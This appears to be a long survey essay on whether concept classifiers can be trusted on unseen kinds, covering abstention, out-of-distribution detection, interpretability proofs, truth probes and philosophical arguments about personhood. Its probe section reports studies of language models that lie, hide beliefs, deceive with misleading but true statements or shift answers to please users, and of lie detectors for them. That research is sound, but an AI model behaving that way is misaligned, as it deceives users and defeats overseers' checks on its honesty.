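Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on Camelyon17. They retrained the final layer in each of the benchmark's ten networks for one to ten passes through the data. Training that layer for longer nearly always raised accuracy slightly on familiar hospitals and lowered it on a new one. The pattern became obvious when they added models trained to rely on different features. They also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets.

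They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on familiar hospitals and widely varying accuracy on the new one. Someone who keeps only the model with the highest accuracy on familiar hospitals will discard the models that do best on new ones.

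A correlation can also be positive on a whole test set but negative on most of its examples. Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset, searched each OOD test set for examples on which models with better familiar accuracy did worse, and checked the result with separate models. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 for all 71,433 images but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000, or 77% of them. On photographs from a new wildlife camera, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 for a subset of about 1,000, or 16%. On PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, they found a clearly negative correlation for only about 6% of the images.

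The search was designed to find negative correlations, but neither chance nor the difficulty of the images explains its success. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often misclassified showed only a weak positive one. It is less clear that anyone could have identified the affected patients in advance. One group of lung-lining conditions was only modestly more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%).

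For a concept classifier, the relevant correlation is the one within each kind. A developer can check it for octopuses by labeling some, but she could then measure the classifier's error rate on octopuses directly. She has no agreed labels for uploads, so she cannot tell whether classifiers that score higher on humans and rocks give better or worse answers about uploads.

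## Declining to answer on unseen kinds

For kinds without agreed labels, the developer can let the classifier abstain (return "don't know") and claim only that it is right whenever it answers "yes" or "no". Two assumptions are enough to prove this claim, even for kinds absent from the training data.

### Answering only where all fitting rules agree

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner reliable if the program it produces returns "yes" only for positive cases, "no" only for negative ones, and "I don't know" for the rest. Their example is the tax authority's concept of a dependent. A teacher breaks the definition into simple parts, such as "is my child or my parent", and for each part the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples. It uses a part only where all the remaining formulas give the same result. A program built this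 way can return "I don't know" for a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter instead of guessing. They note that a program that always returns "I don't know" is also reliable, but useless.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyse the same idea for any hypothesis class F. Let V be the version space, the set of rules in F that fit every label. The classifier answers on an entity x if all the rules in V agree on x, and abstains otherwise.

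The method makes no errors if the true rule f is in F and every label is the one f gives. Under these assumptions, f fits all the labels, so f is in V. If all the rules in V agree on x, their shared answer is f's answer, which is right. The proof doesn't depend on where x came from, so it holds for octopuses as well as for humans.

No other strategy with this guarantee answers more often. If a strategy answered "yes" for an entity on which two rules that fit the data disagree, the rule that gives "no" might be the true one, so the answer could be wrong.

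### What the classifier answers in the running example

The training data here consists of the four original labels plus those for mannequins and sleepers, which eliminated "H" (human form) and "A and B" (acting now and living tissue). It excludes the more contestable label for brain-dead patients. The table shows the answers for four hypothesis classes. It includes a mannequin with a motor that moves its arms (10101), which is also absent from the training data.

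| Hypothesis class | Octopus | Upload | Company | Moving mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "O", "O and S" | yes | yes | abstain | no |
| "O", "O and S", "H and B" | abstain | abstain | abstain | no |
| All rules on at most two features | abstain | abstain | abstain | no |
| All labellings of the 32 descriptions | abstain | abstain | abstain | abstain |

Adding "H and B" (human form and living tissue) to the first class is enough to make the classifier abstain on octopuses and uploads. If the developer also labels brain-dead patients as non-agents, "H and B" no longer fits the labels, and the classifier answers for both again. But if she then adds "O and B" (goal organisation and living tissue), it goes back to abstaining on uploads.

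The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of class. If "agent" means "O and B" and the developer uses the first class, the classifier wrongly classifies uploads as agents. Wrong labels can cause similar errors. Suppose the class is "O", "O and S" and "H", and the people labelling the shop mistakenly mark mannequins as agents. Only "H" fits those labels, so the classifier never abstains, and if the developer means "O", it is wrong about octopuses, uploads and companies.

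### How often it answers

Coverage is the share of cases on which a classifier answers. For a finite class, m training examples and |X| possible descriptions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\min\{|F|, |X|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Even for the class of all labellings, 1,000 examples guarantee a coverage of 97.5% with 95% confidence, although the classifier abstains on every description without a label. This is possible because the theorem measures coverage on the source of the training data, which contains no octopuses. The classifier is guaranteed to make no errors on any kind of entity, but it is guaranteed to answer often only on familiar kinds.

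For infinite classes even the second promise can fail. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, have zero coverage however many examples they receive. They also give a quick way to check whether linear classifiers agree on a new case. The learner adds the case to the training data as a "yes", then as a "no" instead, and abstains if some linear classifier fits the data both times. It would abstain on an octopus, because "O" fits when the octopus is labelled "yes" and "H, B and O together" fits when it is labelled "no". A large neural network can fit almost any labels, so the same check would make it abstain on nearly everything new.

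*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) bounds coverage on a new distribution using a version of the disagreement coefficient, which compares how much rules differ on the old distribution with how much they differ on the new one. The rules "O" and "H and B" agree on all six labelled kinds but disagree on every octopus, so if the class contains both, no such bound can guarantee an answer about octopuses.

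### A guarantee for arbitrary new cases

Requiring complete agreement is strict. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few errors and use unlabelled examples of the new cases to decide where to abstain. Let P be the source of the training data and Q the source of the new cases, which may be any distribution at all. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and the true rule is again in the class. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

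1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on all the labelled examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new ones.
3. If there is such a rule, abstain wherever c and h disagree, and repeat the search on the cases that remain. If there is none, stop.

Every round removes more than a share ε of the new examples, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds. When it ends, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the new examples, because otherwise the search would have found the true rule, which also agrees with h on the labelled data. For future cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε\* and the abstention rate on P is at most ε\*, where

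$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and d is the VC dimension of the class. For the class "O", "O and S" and "H and B", d is 1. With 10,000 examples from each source and 95% confidence, the bounds are 18.7% for errors and 9.4% for abstentions. With a million they are 2.2% and 1.1%. Ordinary learning needs far fewer examples, since its error shrinks roughly as d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can beat the order of √(d/n) when Q is arbitrary.

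The error bound counts mistakes as a share of all new cases, including those on which the classifier abstains. In a mixed batch, the bound can hold even if the classifier gets every case of a rare kind wrong, so the developer should supply a separate batch for each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to cover k sources at once by dividing the tolerance by k + 1.

The theorem limits how often the classifier abstains on P but not on Q. The abstention rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a new kind that shares no description with the training data, this distance is 1, so the classifier may abstain on every member. In the three-rule class, it abstains on every octopus. If h is "O", the search finds "H and B", which agrees with h on all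 the labels and disagrees on every octopus. For uploads, the developer could supply only invented descriptions.

### Mislabelled data and computing time

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption that some rule fits everything. Take the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on the two sources, and let $\lambda_{train}$ and $\lambda_{test}$ be its error on each. Let e be the lowest training error of any rule in the class. If the classifier may abstain on a share η of familiar cases, its error on the new ones is at most

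$$\lambda_{test} + \frac{1}{\eta}(\lambda_{train} + e) + \varepsilon$$

If $\lambda_{train}$ and e are both 1% and η is 10%, the middle term alone is 20%. For uploads, the developer does not know the first term.

Computing time is also an obstacle for large classes of rules. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain that when the training distribution can be anything, this kind of learning is probably intractable even for simple conjunctions such as "H and B and O". They give faster algorithms for known training distributions, such as one in which every combination of yes/no features is equally common. The developer's data don't fit that distribution, since she has labels for only six of the 32 combinations, but with five features she can check the rules one by one.

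### Unfamiliar inputs and changed labels

A more common approach is to train a classifier as usual and have it abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the two main ways to detect such inputs. One measures how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those of the training data. The other uses low confidence in the predicted label as the signal.

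Distance-based and confidence-based detectors can both miss obvious novelties. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

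Using disagreement between retrained networks as the warning sign does not fix this. Li and colleagues argue that such disagreement reflects uncertainty about the model, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. Adding an "other" category helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an "other" category of cups and skyscrapers put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice.

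For a concept classifier, even a perfect detector would not determine whether an entity fits the developer's concept. An octopus looks nothing like a human, but both are agents in her sense of the word. A brain-dead patient looks much like a sleeper, but she labels the patient a non-agent and the sleeper an agent. In the running example, a perfect detector needs only a list of the six labelled descriptions. It would flag both the octopus and the moving mannequin, even though every rule that fits the labels and uses at most two features classifies the mannequin as a non-agent.

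Li and colleagues distinguish changes that preserve the label, such as showing a cat as a cartoon, from the arrival of a new class that none of the available labels fit. They warn that training a classifier to detect new classes can harm its performance on label-preserving changes. A network trained to be unsure about a collection of outliers lost more than 10% accuracy on such changes. The letter-recognition experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues shows a milder form of this problem. They trained on lower-case letters and tested on both lower-case and capital letters. Their simplest method, which abstains on whatever looks clearly different from the training data, kept its accuracy high by abstaining mostly on capitals, even though a capital letter has the same label as its lower-case form.

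### When detection is learnable

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any out-of-distribution detector and any fixed familiar distribution, some new distribution exists on which the detector does no better than guessing. Fang and Li (2024) also prove several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but they find practical settings in which the theorems' conditions do not hold.

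*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) sorts the possible assumptions more finely. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every case the assumptions allow. It is non-uniformly learnable if each case needs only finitely many examples but no single number is enough for all of them.

| Assumption about familiar and new inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
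|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | no | no |
| A known minimum distance separates them | yes | if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and one of them has a density that changes only gradually | yes | if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | no | no |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

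The entries for convex regions apply to inputs with at least two dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove an earlier conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough. Their counterexample is a class of detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. This class has a VC dimension of 1, but no finite sample of familiar numbers reveals which number is missing.

Their general procedure resembles the agreement rule. It considers every pair of familiar and new distributions compatible with the sample, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the new distribution in every pair. When the minimum distance is known, the procedure accepts any input within that distance of a training example. Octopuses, uploads and brain-dead patients all count as familiar if the developer again measures distance by counting differing digits and accepts anything within one digit of a labelled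 kind.

### When someone has to act anyway

Abstaining does little harm if nothing happens until a person has looked at the case. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a machine that imitates an expert's actions in a new environment. At each step, it compares its chosen action with those of several validators, which are other policies that fit the expert's demonstrations equally well, and it stops at the first disagreement. The method needs only a few validators. If 19 validators and one further policy are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree, so the further policy disagrees before all the validators at most one time in 20. Goel and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that a suitable way of choosing validators works against every fitting policy.

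Their guarantee covers only what happens before the machine stops. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over in a blizzard. But if a classifier of personhood abstains on a hospital patient, the staff must still either continue or withdraw treatment. If they treat "don't know" as "no" by default, abstaining has the same consequences as answering "no". Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstaining at different rates for different groups can itself be harmful. Here the classifier abstains mostly on the kinds that the training data left out.

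Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the losses, set earlier at 10 for classifying a person as a non-person and 1 for the opposite mistake. Suppose abstaining sends the case to a review panel that always decides correctly, at a loss of 0.5 per case, and let p be the probability that the entity is a person. The expected loss is 1 − p for answering "yes" and 10p for answering "no", so the panel is the best option when p is between 5% and 50%. For uploads, p can't be determined from the labels, but the developer can compare the worst-case losses, which are 1 for "yes", 10 for "no" and 0.5 for the panel. The panel has the lowest, as long as its members can find the right answer. If the loss from review is greater than 1, always answering "yes" has the lowest worst-case loss.

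## Inspecting what the classifier computes

So far the developer has judged her classifier by its answers, but she can also look inside it, because she has all the trained network's parameters. Inspection could support two claims. The computation claim is that the network computes a particular function g on every input in a stated range. The concept claim is that g is the concept she means by "agent". If both are true, the classifier gives the intended answer on every kind in that range, including kinds absent from training.

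### Proving what a network computes

If the classifier reads only the five yes/no features, she can run it on all 32 possible descriptions, and the answers establish exactly what it computes. Suppose they match "O and S" (goal organisation and a single body). She then knows, without any labelled companies, that the classifier answers "no" for every company. It differs from "O" on exactly eight descriptions, which have goal organisation but no single body. One of the eight (00110) would fit a swarm of robots with a common goal, which she may never have thought to test. If she means "O", she has found a mistake. If she hasn't decided whether an agent must have a single body, she can see from the list what she has to decide, but it gives her no reason to decide either way.

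A classifier that reads text has far too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16,777,216 possible inputs. By studying the networks' parameters, they found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copy the number with the most weight. This let them skip most of the inputs. They had to assume that any part of a network that the explanation didn't cover lowered performance as much as possible.

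| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each part works | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The true accuracy was 99.9% throughout, so the lower figures reflect gaps in the explanation. Each theorem has the form

$$E_{(x,y) \sim D}[s(M(x), y)] \geq b$$

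where M is the network, y is the correct label for the input x, and s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. D can be any distribution that one can specify, so in principle a proof could cover uploads, which a test set from the training source cannot. (As with test scores, she would need a separate bound for each kind.) But someone has to supply y. For the largest of four numbers, arithmetic supplies it. For uploads, the developer would have to say what the right answer is before she could prove that the classifier gives it.

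Researchers are still far from proofs of this kind for large models. *Compact Proofs* relied on people to write a proof for each network, and small unexplained errors in one part of a network can multiply in the next. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof, in small networks that had learned operations from group theory. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity of many layers into one shared set of features. The bounds are informative for single layers of a certain type, but for whole models the errors are too large to prove anything useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds small subnetworks that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, and demonstrates this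 on image models.

People usually explain a language model's layer using a stand-in, a second network trained to imitate that layer with features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how stable these explanations are when the input is reworded. In its opening example, the most active features for a sentence describe growing a pathogen, but after a small paraphrase they describe workplace culture. When a language model reworded whole sentences, the average overlap between the 20 most active features before and after was 0.13 to 0.54, depending on the model, where 1 means identical sets. Some of this instability comes from the models being explained. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed the predicted next word 21% of the time. The paper also gives the first formal limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the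 layer it imitates. These limits apply to one layer at a time and to rewordings of a given sentence. To cover octopuses in this way, a developer would need a region of inputs that includes descriptions of octopuses and a verifier that can handle the whole network.

### Probes for truth

A cheaper form of inspection trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Probes are themselves concept classifiers, and researchers have tested one concept, truth, on many kinds of statement. They run a language model on statements labelled true or false and record the activations h at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. A linear probe then learns weights w such that

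$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the hope is that statements the model represents as true lie further along it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an early version of this method on a 33-billion-parameter model, using small neural networks as probes. Probes trained on other topics, such as animals and cities, classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and a probe that ignored "not" would get about 18%. When the training data also included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and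 60%.

They list properties that a probe could have learned instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Labels on negated statements can rule out the first. "True and commonly believed" is harder to rule out, because people can label a statement confidently only if its truth is well established. The developer has the same problem with agents, since she can label only the kinds whose status as agents or non-agents few people doubt.

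Dropping the labels doesn't help. Burns and colleagues had proposed training a probe only to be coherent, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1 and neither is close to one half. But for any property P,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

so "true and commonly believed" passes this test as well as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements and their negations, the probes were right 50% to 57% of the time. Most of them had learned to detect whether the sentence contained a negation.

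### How far probes transfer

The failure on negation depends on the model and the layer. Most later work reports AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes on early layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ranked plain statements almost perfectly and negated ones almost exactly backwards. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled both, so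 testing only on plain statements would not have shown which layers' probes also worked on negated ones.

The broadest results come from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which covers five types of truth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes scored above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two new types of lie. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asks for false statements, so a true one goes against what the user expects. Probes trained on this second type scored about 0.28 on the original five. One probe trained on all the types did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but training on a few types didn't produce it. Because this probe was tested only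 on types it was trained on, its performance on a new type is unknown.

Classifiers score lower when tested on whole types of example left out of training. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and more varied training data did not close the gap. Transfer between types of lie tracked how similar they were on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of false claim to be incapable also caught deliberately bad chess, but a detector trained on factual lies did not catch lies told in role-play. Asking a much larger model, without special training, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's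 answer is correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.58 on familiar datasets, 0.29 on a dataset left out of training and 0.25 after training on a different task.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared models prompted to lie with models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 for the prompted models and 0.50 to 0.65 for the trained ones. A fourth, which reads the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 for the trained models, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to confirm what each model believed. They point out that labelling a statement as a lie already requires a way to find out what the model believes,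 so the test can include only lies detectable by other means.

The experiment closest to the running example is in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). A language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is rewarded for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations receives the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the rewarded answer. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the rewarded answer sum to 1. In one model, the AUROC for truth on rival conversations averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means the probe tracked the rewarded answer almost perfectly. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on ally conversations had AUROCs for truth of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival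 conversations.

A probe trained on both sorts of conversation scored 1.000 for truth. It had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement. To copy the remedy, the developer would need labelled examples from the rival side, which for "O" and "O and S" would be companies.

Nor can she predict transfer without such labels. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the weights u of a probe trained on one dataset with the weights v of a probe trained on another, using

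$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the second dataset, so that directions in which the activations hardly vary count for little. This number accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the first probe did on the second dataset. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found a similarly close relation, never below 93%, across 24 datasets that also covered gender and general language tasks. But computing v takes labelled examples from the new source.

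### Information, use and intervention

A good probe score may reflect only what the wording of the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading it against two reference points. The floor is the share of the variation in the target that simple inputs, such as the words alone, can predict. The ceiling is the share that the full input can predict. The probe's achievement is then

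$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0.6 gives U = 0.25 when the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but U = 0.91 when the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65. Garg rechecked four influential studies of language models, including one on truth, and found that the text itself largely explained some of their claims while others held up. A probe for "agent" could get its score from words such as "breathes" and "walks", which wouldn't help it classify an upload.

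Activations may contain genuine information that plays no part in the network's output. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what he believes or acts on. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and observe the effect on the output. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with 1,024 factual questions. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one type of truth widened the gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average. Pushing along the general direction, which detected truth across all types, narrowed it by 0.07. The best direction for detecting truth evidently did not improve the answers, though the effects are small and factual questions may favour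 directions learned from factual statements.

Intervening on a network's internal representations can distinguish rules that ordinary inputs don't. Suppose the developer has found where her network represents O and S. Switching off O while the network processes an octopus would change the answer from "yes" to "no" under both "O" and "O and S". Switching off S while it processes an awake human would change the answer only under "O and S". The second test therefore gives her evidence about how the network would classify companies without her having to describe one to it. The result may not carry over, because the edited activations may be unlike any that a real description of a company would produce. Even if the intervention shows that the network relies on S, she still has to decide whether agency depends on it.

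A detector can miss the concept it is meant to detect even when we understand perfectly what it computes. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe proven to detect every false statement would therefore still not be a detector of deception.

### Writing a definition instead

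The developer could replace the learned classifier with an explicit definition. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent causally, as roughly a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. This definition does not depend on a system's material, human form or number of bodies. A company meets it if it would change its prices when customers began to react differently. An ordinary thermostat does not, because it would keep switching at the same temperature if someone connected it to a cooler instead of the heater.

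Applying the definition requires a causal model of the system and its surroundings. The model includes ordinary variables, such as where a mouse goes and whether it finds cheese, and "mechanism" variables that control how each ordinary variable is determined. An algorithm then identifies the agents from the pattern of influences among the variables. Two people who start from the same model will get the same result and can check each other's steps, but nobody can check the steps of a large neural network in this way.

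However, the result depends on the causal model used. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the algorithm finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but none in a version without them, although both describe essentially the same situation. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent what the agent values. The paper instead proposes a graded measure that works in ordinary causal models and is based on how well assuming a goal predicts a system's behaviour. A developer who adopts this measure has to choose how goal-directed a system must be to count as an agent.

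Sleeping people raise a similar problem. A sleeping person would not adapt to much over the next minute but would over the next day, so the answer depends on the model's time span. The developer also needs a way to obtain the causal model. If a learned system builds it from text or video, the developer again has to ask whether that system is reliable on octopuses.

Suppose she settles all of this and the definition classifies companies as agents. A critic who thinks an agent needs a single body, or experiences, can accept every step of the calculation and still reject the definition. So even when the claim about the computation is as secure as it can be, the claim about the concept remains open to argument.

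### Concepts on which many learners converge

A defender of learned classifiers might reply that good concepts are not arbitrary. If learners with different architectures and training data all group things the same way, the grouping probably reflects something in the world. That would give the developer a reason, which the labels alone do not provide, to prefer "agent" to "agent\*" and to describe entities by O rather than by R (whether H and O match).

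There is some evidence for this. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, which includes comparisons with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

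Researchers also disagree about how much models' representations converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued that using larger models and combining comparisons across many layers both inflate similarity scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their correction, which compares each score with those expected by chance when the pairing between the two models' items is shuffled. After the correction, measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size. Larger models still matched more closely on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that applying the correction to the highest score across layers can itself remove the trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

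Agreement between models about which entities are similar would be weak support for a classifier. Two models could both place companies near clubs and governments, and uploads near robots, yet disagree about whether companies or uploads are agents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a shared statistical pattern does not determine what a representation is about and may be a spurious correlation that many models have learned.

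Language models also learn from much the same human writing, so they may converge on what people commonly say. Bao and colleagues concede that their own probes probably capture an overlap between objective truth and widely accepted belief. People often write that a company "wants" or "fears" something. Models trained on such sentences could all come to group companies with agents, whether or not the writers meant it literally.

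## Arguing for sleepers, animals, uploads and groups

A developer who knows exactly what a network computes must still argue that it computes the right concept. Philosophers and scientists have made such arguments about all four of her unseen kinds, mostly without classifiers in mind. Each argument depends on an invariance, a claim that some difference between awake humans and the new kind doesn't change the label. Statistical comparisons across environments can't support that claim when the labelled cases don't vary in the relevant feature, so it needs other support.

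Much of this literature concerns not "agent" but two other concepts, "subject of experience" and "person". An entity is a subject of experience, or "conscious", if it feels like something to be that entity. A person is, roughly, a being with the moral standing of an ordinary adult human. Awake humans fall under all three concepts, and few people think that rocks, trees or thermostats fall under any. The developer's four original labels would therefore have been the same whichever concept she meant.

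### Sleepers and anaesthetised patients

A developer who extends the label "person" from an awake human to a sleeping one relies on the claim that people remain persons when they stop exercising a capacity they still have. The best argument for this claim is that the alternative is hard to believe. If personhood required present experience, a person would cease to exist during every dreamless sleep and under general anaesthesia.

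The claim also fits how we talk about capacities in general. Negro and Mudrik's *Extrapolating other consciousnesses* gives the example of wood, which keeps its capacity to burn even where there is no oxygen.

The same invariance fails for "conscious now". Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, remarks that a sleeping twin would not share his experiences, however similar their brains. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, likewise separate tests of whether a system is conscious at the moment from tests of whether it has the capacity to be. A developer can use four conditions to see which rule for "person" she accepts:

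| Condition | If personhood needs present experience | If personhood needs a lasting capacity for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid dream | person | person |
| Dreamless sleep | not a person | person |
| General anaesthesia | not a person | person |
| Brain death | not a person | not a person |

The two rules disagree only in the middle two rows, and only if the sleeper and the patient experience nothing. Bayne and colleagues report that scientists still debate how much consciousness remains in sleep and under sedation. If some faint experience lasts all night, sleepers are persons under both rules, and she would need another case to choose between them.

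Anaesthesia also shows that the argument needs a capacity more durable than a readiness to wake up, such as having a brain that could support experience once the drug wears off. A loud noise wakes a sleeper but not an anaesthetised patient, so the patient has lost that readiness, but most people would still call the patient a person.

The best objection is that this durable capacity has no clear limit. Suppose a comatose patient could recover, but only if surgeons repaired damaged tissue. One could say the patient has a capacity that the injury blocks, or has lost a capacity that surgery could restore. A fetus raises a similar question, since it will normally develop the capacity but may not have it yet. The developer can avoid deciding these cases by restricting her claim to sleep and routine anaesthesia.

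For those two conditions the evidence is unusually good, because people wake up. Bayne and colleagues suggest recovery as a standard for judging tests on unresponsive patients. The standard is imperfect because a patient who dies of an infection may have had the capacity until the end. Measures of present brain activity are less relevant. The perturbational complexity index, for example, measures how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. A low reading in deep sleep is evidence about what the sleeper is experiencing, but it is little evidence about whether he or she is still a person.

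### Why a consciousness test is hard to validate on animals

An octopus may be as awake as any human, but it differs in body and ancestry. An argument from humans to octopuses therefore requires the link between experience and some observable marker to be invariant across species. Such markers include certain kinds of learning, signs of planning, and behaviour that resembles reporting.

The sensitivity of a test based on such a marker is the share of conscious cases that pass, and its specificity is the share of unconscious cases that fail. Measuring either requires already knowing which cases are conscious. Bayne and colleagues observe that scientists have no independent way to find this out, and would not need the tests if they had one.

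A test's accuracy in humans may not hold for other kinds of entity. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in humans, and a scientist is 50% confident that octopuses are conscious. If both figures hold for octopuses, a pass raises her confidence to about 95%. If unconscious octopuses would also pass 90% of the time, her confidence stays at 50%. Doctors treat command following as strong evidence of consciousness in patients, but Bayne and colleagues think it would be implausible to treat it as reliable evidence in AI systems.

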